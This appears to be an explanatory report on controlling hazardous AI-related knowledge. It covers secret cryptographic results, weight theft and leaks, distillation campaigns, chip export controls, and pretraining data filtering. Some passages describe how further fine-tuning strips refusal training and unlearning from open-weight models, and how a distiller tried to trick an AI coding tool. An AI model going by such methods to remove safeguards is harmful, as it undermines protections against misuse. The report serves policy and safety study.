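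Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider how American courts would treat two policies. One would classify dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. The other would require companies to get a licence before releasing a model. They warn of legal obstacles even though they think both policies are sound and work for organizations concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

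They expect classification to be harder to defend in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects academic research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. They call a ban on publishing such research a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. To win, the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The judge who stopped *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979 thought the danger was great enough, but no higher court ruled on the case.

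Most papers on training methods would not meet the immediacy requirement. A reader would still need chips, data and months of work, and then somebody would have to misuse the resulting model. A court might treat exact instructions for making a weapon differently. The government could argue that AI moves so fast that any delay in acting would be fatal, but it would need evidence about the particular paper.

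A licence for releasing models has better prospects. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which no person can read. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, though they wrongly describe Snuffle as a tool for finding security flaws. The appeals panel's opinion in that case dealt with source code, so it gives little guidance on weights. The DVD ruling may be a better guide, because it suggests that the government could restrict weights because of what they do, even if a court called them speech.

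A licensing scheme would still need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to appeal, which the export rules in Bernstein's case lacked. Congress would probably have to pass a law to create it, and Mark and Scher worry that an agency's normal procedures would be too slow for AI. Export law is already available, and in June 2026 the government used it to require licences before Anthropic supplied its two most advanced models to any foreigner (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

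All these limits apply to the government. A company doesn't need a court's permission to withhold its own research, and two recent cases in cryptography depended on a company's decision to do so.

### Google's hidden circuits

A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built, would break much of today's encryption, including RSA and the elliptic-curve cryptography behind Bitcoin. Defenders want to know how large it would have to be so they can judge how soon to switch to post-quantum cryptography.

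In March 2026, researchers at Google and their collaborators estimated that breaking a standard elliptic-curve key would take fewer than half a million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), roughly a twentieth of earlier estimates. Their paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), withheld the circuits, which are the detailed sequences of operations. They argued that defenders needed to know only the resources an attack would require, while the circuits would mainly help attackers.

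Since readers could not check circuits they had not seen, the team published a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing why. They wrote a public program to test a secret circuit on 9,000 inputs. The program generated the inputs from the circuit, so that the team could not choose ones that worked. Cryptographic software then produced a proof that the program had run and that the circuit had passed. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company used bugs in the program to "prove" an even better result that it did not have. Google fixed the bugs, and its estimates were unaffected.

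The secret lasted two months, until Schrottenloher published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His circuits needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. He also released his code so that anyone could reproduce the result.

Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement a year earlier, was not surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he explains that he had wanted to publish but met objections, and that the proof was a compromise. The team had already published the main idea four months before, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Within days of the announcement, a participant in the mailing-list discussion *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026) had guessed that the result came from similar published work.

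Gidney now thinks researchers should publish openly. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments also learn whom to threaten for the details. The first argument is weaker here because Schrottenloher was already a specialist and might have found the circuits without any publicity. But the announcement did attract others. According to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization*, entrants in a public contest soon improved on Google's circuit by 8.4% on a combined measure of size and operations. They included amateurs using AI, and Google's testing program scored the entries. AI systems can search for better answers when a program can check each one automatically.

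Google had reached its decision after talking to the US government, and Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other teams to withhold details too. Justin Drake, a co-author of the paper, called it "academic censorship". He advised people to assume from now on that the best algorithms would stay secret. *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* quotes him as saying that a blackout in publications would be a "tell-tale sign". Georgy Flerov had noticed such a blackout in publications on fission in 1942.

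### What Anthropic published

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that one of its AI models had found about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. It had given them to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and also to the US government. Anthropic had followed a similar procedure in the summer with an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and announced it on a public mailing list when releasing the paper.

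The most important lattice result is a new quantum attack. The computation it needs grows more slowly with key size than in earlier attacks, so longer keys would add less protection than experts had believed. At the key sizes in use, it is far slower than earlier attacks that are already impractical. The outside experts called its scale "galactic" in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They welcomed the publication, expected others to improve the attack and recommended continuing the switch to post-quantum standards.

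Openness had a clear benefit here because cryptographers need to see the attack to judge how far it might improve, and the world is about to rely on these standards for decades. The risk was small because the attack threatened no existing system. It still caused alarm, and Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) mentions days of rumours about a "bombshell" beforehand.

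### What the companies and governments withheld

Two days later three US agencies announced that AI companies had reported "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". These were the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic had found separately. The agencies gave no details. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that it was unclear at first whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice paper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that it did not.

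The public does not know who decided to keep the details secret. The companies are withholding their methods, but they may be following the government's wishes. According to Martin, the NCSC learned of the discovery through classified channels, and its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA". The US government can classify its own documents about the weakness, but it has no general power to classify what a private company discovers about codes, because the "born secret" rule covers only nuclear information. Keeping the details secret therefore probably depends on the companies' agreement.

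The warning revealed to every government and criminal group that a weakness exists and that AI can find it. The NSA also told operators of its most sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken these methods, and none had been approved for those networks anyway, so the list may not point to the weakness. Many readers assumed the worst, but experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

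The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for Google's circuits. Google's attack needed a machine that does not exist, whereas Whitehouse would not say whether this one needs a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it, which leaves hostile states as the main concern. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. If so, publishing the method could expose old messages even after everyone has switched to the post-quantum standards. Defenders also need the details less than usual. A programmer has to know what an ordinary software flaw is to fix it, but a company can replace old cryptography without knowing what is wrong with it. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the official advice in a joint statement, according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026).

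But secrecy also means that an operator who cannot replace every system at once doesn't know which to replace first, and that independent experts cannot check whether the official reassurance is justified. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because part of its job is to break foreign codes, and an unpublished weakness could help. Gidney's objection applies too, since the governments have told every capable AI developer that there is something to find.

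How long the secret needs to last depends on who is switching. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish within about seven months of the warning. Open-weight models may trail the best closed ones in cyber abilities by no more than that, so if a comparable model is enough to rediscover the secret, even this quick switch leaves little margin. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, but the NCSC's deadline for the most important remaining systems is the end of 2030. American agencies have until 2035, and it is hard to believe that the secret will last that long.

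## Model weights and training methods: thefts, leaks and open releases

A thief who reaches the weights of a leading AI model can copy them within hours, even though they take up far more space than a weakness in a cipher, which may fit on a few pages. A trillion weights at one byte each make eight trillion bits, which a network line carrying a billion bits a second can move in about 2.2 hours. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the top open models at about this size. Companies with closed models rarely publish the sizes of theirs, but a file five times as large would still take only about eleven hours.

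A developer can slow the copying by limiting how fast data can leave the servers. At a million bits a second, the same file would take 93 days to copy, while the model could still send out about 20,000 words of answers every second. The limit helps less if the thief compresses the file first. Davis Brown and colleagues found that a thief can compress weights much further than an ordinary user would, because a thief can accept a long wait to unpack them. Tenfold compression would cut the 93 days to about nine.

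### Running a copy

Nvidia's B200, a common AI chip, has about 180 gigabytes of fast memory, so six of them can just hold the terabyte. A standard server has eight, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy, or $32 an hour to rent at an assumed $4 per chip. Training is far more expensive. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

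A user who can tolerate slower output needs less hardware. In January 2025 the engineer Matthew Carrigan published a parts list for a $6,000 computer that ran the full version of R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The computer had a lot of ordinary memory and no AI chips. It wrote six to eight tokens (words or parts of words) a second, slightly faster than most people read. This worked because R1 uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

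So the need for hardware doesn't reliably stop one person from asking a stolen model questions, but it is a much bigger obstacle to running thousands of copies at once, for example to break into many companies or do AI research.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Even a single company keeps many copies of a model. During training, developers regularly save snapshots called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure doesn't waste weeks of work. The training run also spreads several copies of the weights across different chips. Once the model is on sale, every group of chips that runs it for customers needs its own copy. A developer that served customers with 100,000 chips, in groups of eight, would have 12,500 copies in memory, often in data centres that belong to other companies.

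Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. A developer can wipe its disks in front of inspectors, but the inspectors cannot tell whether somebody made another copy earlier. Tamper-proof logs would reveal only copies made through the logged system. An attacker might also work out the weights from physical signals the chips give off, which would be easiest for the developer because it controls the building. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, but this argument doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are.

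The French government was able to have Morande's libel destroyed in 1774 because he still had the whole edition. A government that wanted to withdraw a model would have to take the developer's word that it had handed over every copy.

### Break-ins and leaks

The most recent known case happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, notes that the company's first notice said it had found no unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets. A month later the company corrected this, saying that in a limited set of accounts the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). 林 describes the last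 item as incomplete model weights. Fireworks has not explained whether that means half-trained models or parts of finished ones.

Fireworks then suffered another breach. Criminals attacked a cloud provider on 23 October and used it the next day to reach Fireworks' development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A developer's own security therefore doesn't protect copies that it or its customers keep with other firms.

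The intruders probably wanted access to models rather than their weights. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Running a model at a victim's expense is worth more to these criminals than having the weights. Google's investigators found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims.

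The best-known leak, of Meta's LLaMA models, is much older. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, much as Rome had licensed named readers. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were already passing the files directly to each other. Within another week or so, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had trained it to follow instructions on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Meta released LLaMA's successor openly that July.

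A similar leak happened in January 2024, when a compressed version of an unreleased model by the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. The people responsible for both leaks seem to have had legitimate access, as Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall did at Los Alamos. The LLaMA leak is good evidence of how fast weights spread but little evidence of what happens when a dangerous model leaks, because the early LLaMA models were too weak to do much damage.

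No theft of a leading closed model's complete weights appears to have become public. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can be hard to notice. Fireworks needed a month and outside investigators to discover what the intruders had accessed. A government that stole weights would also have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

Developers deliberately published most of the model weights now in circulation. Open release brings users and outside improvements to a company whose models cannot match the leading closed ones, and several of the strongest Chinese developers have made it their main strategy.

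### Copying abilities through the front door

Distillation lets a company copy a rival model's abilities without stealing its weights or being given them. The company only has to ask the model enough questions, discard the bad answers and train its own model on the rest. Answers that include the model's reasoning steps are especially useful, because they also show how to reach the result.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The three US agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from the models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

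American developers try to block Chinese customers, so the companies allegedly went through resellers known as "transfer stations" and through services that hide users' identities. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a developer blocked one route, their software switched to another. According to the agencies, MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

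The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development and not a supplement to it, but the quantities in their advisory suggest a more limited role. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly ordinary text and code. Five billion tokens of distilled answers would add about 0.03% to that. But the later stage of training, which turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant, takes far less data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one important step for R1, which would be a few billion tokens if each example had a few thousand. The amounts in the advisory could therefore supply most of that later stage, but the company would still have to build the underlying model itself.

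Distilled data is also cheap. Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 4.5 output is $15 per million tokens, so five billion tokens cost $75,000. Raising the price enough to stop a large company would drive away most ordinary customers.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with its claims. It lists twelve models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight came out after R1's first release in January 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until late September 2025. DeepSeek has updated both R1 and V3 under the same names, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The list for Moonshot includes an OpenAI model with open weights, which anyone may download and use.

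Anthropic had published more specific figures in February 2026, attributing more than 13 million exchanges with its models to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The first two numbers fit an industrial campaign, but 150,000 exchanges could hardly be the core of a model's training. The figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, though, so DeepSeek's real total may be much higher.

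The Chinese government rejected the advisory in general terms. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance, and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry says that distillation is normal throughout the industry and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that neither the ministry nor, as far as anyone knew, the companies had answered the specific allegations.

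DeepSeek's researchers responded to earlier accusations in 2025, when *Nature* published their paper on R1. They said they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its general training data, which came from the web, would have included some AI-written text.

The other reply concerned Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build it (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, answered that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that researching, distilling, training and releasing a model in fifteen days must be a Guinness record, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast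 US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers also complained that the accusers had offered no evidence.

Fifteen days is too short to train a leading model from scratch, so Fable cannot have been the basis of K3, but it is long enough to add Fable's answers at the end of training. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The American companies see the traffic and are in the best position to know, but they compete with the companies they accuse.

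The three agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a rival's training data without alerting it. But a developer that suspects the wrong customer would be secretly selling that customer worse answers, and the agencies report that the Chinese companies already check answers for tampering.

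### How far behind are open models?

The four-to-seven-month lag that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 applied only to cyber abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had found an average lag of about three months on a general index of abilities in October 2025. A year earlier, it had put the lag at about a year. These studies measured different things, so they don't show that the lag shrank and then grew, but none of the recent ones suggests a lag of years.

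According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned in September 2026 that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so the gap between the two would be less than six months. This is only weak evidence, because the warning was not a measurement and Anthropic was talking about a competitor.

All these figures compare models that people outside the companies can test. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so open models are further behind the best existing AI than the figures show. Defenders therefore have somewhat more time than these estimates suggest when a hazard appears only in unreleased models, as with the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026. But each figure is an average across tasks, and an open model could catch up sooner on the one task that matters to an attacker.

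### Methods that fit in somebody's head

Researchers who change jobs take years of knowledge about training methods with them, whereas stealing model weights can mean copying a terabyte of data. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employers can still sue over trade secrets, but proving that a former employee used remembered information is much harder than proving that they took documents.

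Over about a year, while working at Google, Linwei Ding copied confidential material about its AI computing systems into a notes program, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. If Ding had instead joined a rival and explained from memory how Google organised its chips, there might have been no case.

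Other companies can also discover a method themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers had developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The total computation was around 10²¹ operations. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, eight would take about three and a half days and cost about $2,000 to rent at $3 per chip per hour.

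That sum covers only the experiments on an idea that worked. Researchers also spend money testing ideas that fail, and Scher notes that many ideas that look good in small experiments stop helping in large ones. Finding out which ones still help takes far more chips. The estimate also relies on two unusually well-documented models. The methods that companies have kept secret may be the ones that needed large experiments, since such methods are the hardest for others to find.

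The best-known test of how long such a secret lasts began in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not explain the training in detail and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many tests, with a paper on how it worked. The main step was to give the model problems whose answers a program could check, and to reward it for getting them right. Moonshot published a similar method the same week.

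Rivals therefore needed only four months once they knew the approach worked. OpenAI had kept it secret for longer than that, since press reports show the project existed by November 2023. The announcement itself probably gave rivals much of the help they needed, and Craig Gidney made a similar argument about Google's circuits. If the American agencies are right that DeepSeek was already distilling OpenAI's models, R1 may not have been a fully independent rediscovery.

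Another case took longer. In February 2024, Google announced a model that could read about a million tokens at once and gave few details of how it did so. Eleven months later, MiniMax published an open-weight model with the same capacity, using a design of its own. Neither case can be used to estimate how long a typical secret lasts, because outsiders hear about a method only after somebody publishes it. A method that rivals have failed to find for three years would not be among the known cases. IBM's attack on ciphers stayed secret for sixteen years, and for most of that time hardly anyone could have known there was something to look for.

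Companies now guard even the evidence that they have good methods. Anthropic gave internal data to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so the public has to take METR's word for much of a finding that governments might want to act on. Competitors still learned that using AI for research helps, though most were already trying it.

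Scher proposes ways for governments to verify an agreement to stop some AI research, including interviews, whistleblower rewards, review before publication and resident auditors. Probably tens of thousands of people at most can advance the leading models, so inspectors could keep track of many of them. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut the research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Scher labels this estimate speculative, but the chilling effects in Venice and Qing China make a large drop plausible. The plan becomes much harder to carry out once AI systems do most of the research, because a government cannot interview every copy of a program or notice when one is moved to another organization.

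### Guarding the file

In 2024 RAND set out five security levels for model weights, each of which aims to stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attackers it aims to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a limited effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

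RAND thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its recommendations include keeping copies of the weights in fewer places, limiting how many people can access them and requiring more than one person to approve access.

Google DeepMind's safety policy recommends RAND's security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, which doesn't show that the company has reached them. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was protecting its new Claude Opus 4 with more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. It intended these to stop criminal groups and most other attackers outside government, but did not claim they would stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. The protection therefore came close to RAND's level 3 but fell short on insiders.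 Developers may have improved their security since then, though outsiders have little way to check.

The case for better security is strong, because it restricts nobody's speech and gives the world time even if it eventually fails. But researchers who need two approvals to open a file work more slowly, so a company in a close race has a reason to skip the precaution. Security also can't protect anything a company decides to publish, and it can't stop distillation, since the distiller uses the model the same way a paying customer does.

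### Counting chips

A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Barnett argues that governments can track new chips much more easily than chips already on the market. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful chips to China.

Smugglers have found ways around export controls on AI chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the trade. Typically, a company in a third country buys the chips legally and then ships them to China.

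Chinese companies that could rent chips abroad didn't need smugglers, because the export rules covered the movement of hardware but not its remote use. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data-centre owners now have a reason to check who their customers are, but a Chinese developer could rent through a front company or split its work among several small providers.

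The rule is too recent for anyone to know how well it works. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely. If that is right, the controls could cause a useful delay. But the estimate assumes the best case, in which the rule cuts off Moonshot's access completely, and companies that oppose a regulation tend to exaggerate its effects.

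Better training methods gradually weaken any limit on chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After one year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 at the slowest rate and fewer than 1,700 at the fastest. Controls also give China more reason to develop its own chips. That would move production beyond American reach, as the export rules on encryption seem to have done with some software.

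Chip controls are much better at slowing the training of new models than at stopping people from running existing ones. Barnett expects that a dangerous model would very likely run on a cluster too small for governments to monitor. He therefore proposes controlling large training runs to prevent such models from being created.

### Restricting open release

A government could also forbid developers to publish the weights of their most capable models. The United States has been cautious about this. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. In 2026 the government required licences for Anthropic's two most advanced models, which were also closed.

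The main argument for restricting releases is that a developer cannot take them back. Barnett rates both the publication of a catastrophically dangerous model and the discovery of better training methods as almost impossible to undo, but most hardware problems as only difficult to reverse. Waiting a few months before release would do little harm by comparison and would give defenders time to prepare.

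But many people use open models for good reasons. Notion, which makes software for organising documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product. Outside researchers can study open weights directly, and customers need not depend on a few large companies that can raise prices or refuse service. A licensing rule that defines danger vaguely might also scare developers away from harmless models, as the rule on obscenity scared Venetian printers away from Italian stories.

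An American restriction would also stop at the border, as the Index did. China's commerce ministry advertises Chinese open models as available to all companies, including American ones, so users could switch to models from Moonshot or Z.AI within a day.

The US government could still pressure the companies that run open models for others, such as Fireworks, because they are easy to find. Many businesses use these services to avoid buying and maintaining their own chips. If the services had to refuse to run a particular model, most of its business users would probably choose another. But somebody who wanted it for an attack could still download the file and run it slowly on a $6,000 computer.

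## Removing hazardous knowledge from models and vetting their users

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot supervise the people who run it, but it can try to leave the most dangerous know-how out of the model. Before training, developers can remove documents on hazardous subjects, which is called data filtering. After training, they can teach the model to refuse certain requests or try to remove hazardous knowledge it has learned. Once the model is in use, they can screen requests and limit some abilities to vetted users. Screening and vetting give no protection once the weights are public, because they depend on the developer running the model.

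### Why refusal and forgetting come undone

Developers teach a finished model to refuse by training it on dangerous requests paired with refusals. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that this leaves the knowledge in the model's weights. Unlearning methods retrain the model to perform badly on the whole subject, but they tend to change how the model uses its knowledge more than they remove it. Some researchers compare the result to a thin wrapper around abilities that remain.

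Anyone who has the weights can continue training the model, and a little more training can remove its safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing safeguards rarely survive more than a few hundred steps of further training, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Users can even remove them by accident. In the same study, circuit breaking, a leading method, soon failed when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

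The main argument for filtering training data is that further training can uncover much less in a model that never learned the subject. An attacker has to teach the model the subject instead, which takes more data and time.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the data. To measure hazardous knowledge without spreading it, they used an existing exam on biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

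Their filter had two stages. The first was a simple text search of more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 key terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers. Any document with fewer than two of these terms passed. In the main phase of training, 91.58% of documents passed. The second stage was a small AI classifier, which the researchers had trained partly on examples labelled by experts and which could then judge the other 8.42%. The filtering took an estimated 0.83% as much computing power as training the model.

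For the main phase, though, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed all of the 8.42% of documents that the word list had flagged. One version of the model used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering therefore removed many harmless documents too. Like the Index's bans by author, the word list saved a great deal of reading by removing texts that nobody had examined.

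Removing those documents left scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension about the same, although EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary for general readers, mentions a slight drop in general knowledge under the stricter filter. On questions about hazardous biology, the filtered models scored close to chance when they had to rate each answer separately. They did better when they could compare the choices, and on that version circuit breaking suppressed performance more than filtering did. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original exam, where chance is 25%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

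Filtering's advantage was clearest when the models were tampered with. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. The best methods applied after training had failed more than ten times sooner. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

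But a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

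They also tried something close to flooding, by mixing false statements about hazardous biology into the last phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the fake documents taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

In 2025 the team thought a model's ability to use supplied text mattered little, because a person who can find the text can read it without help. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, written in the autumn of 2026, O'Brien calls this a mistake from the time when people mostly used AI as a chatbot. O'Brien can code but gets much more done with AI agents, and an attacker could benefit in the same way. O'Brien now worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution.

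### Has the result held?

Later work confirms that filtering makes a model worse at the removed subject and does little harm to its performance on other subjects. The findings are much less encouraging about how long the effect lasts once somebody has the model's weights.

Anthropic's own experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect. Removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data lowered accuracy on a hazardous-knowledge exam from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's hazardous knowledge, with no significant loss on other tests. A filter that used a second, larger model to confirm each removal did not lower the score at all, even though the larger model had been the best at identifying dangerous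 text in artificial test documents. A filter's accuracy on test documents is therefore a poor guide to its effect on real data.

Filtering seems to get more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data, which is very close to expurgation. Their largest model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold cut in computing power.

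*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with up to five billion weights. None of these models is larger than the original 6.9 billion weights, and leading open-weight models have about a trillion, so the trend would have to continue a long way to hold for them.

The tests of durability disagree partly because they measure different things. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine, and measured how much further training a filtered model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A filtered model with a billion weights needed only about 100,000 tokens. Training the model to do badly on medical text at regular intervals while it learned everything else raised this to 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as much.

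A twentyfold improvement is large, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model read in its original training, and far below the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. Predicting the next word of a medical paper is probably easier to learn than answering exam questions about it, because much of the paper is standard phrasing. Rathi and Radford's figures suggest that the method of filtering matters too. In their largest models, filtering whole documents lasted only 1.5 times as long as a standard method of forgetting, while removing individual words lasted 13 times as long.

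Developers of biological models already filter their training data. The makers of ESM3-open, which learns from the sequences of natural proteins instead of from text, left out many viral proteins, and the makers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA, left out viruses that infect animals and plants. In the most direct test of filtering in biology, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, and about as well on others. Retraining then restored almost all of the lost performance. It cost more for larger models, but under $80 even for the largest, which had three billion weights. These results don't measure how much harm anyone could do with such a model.

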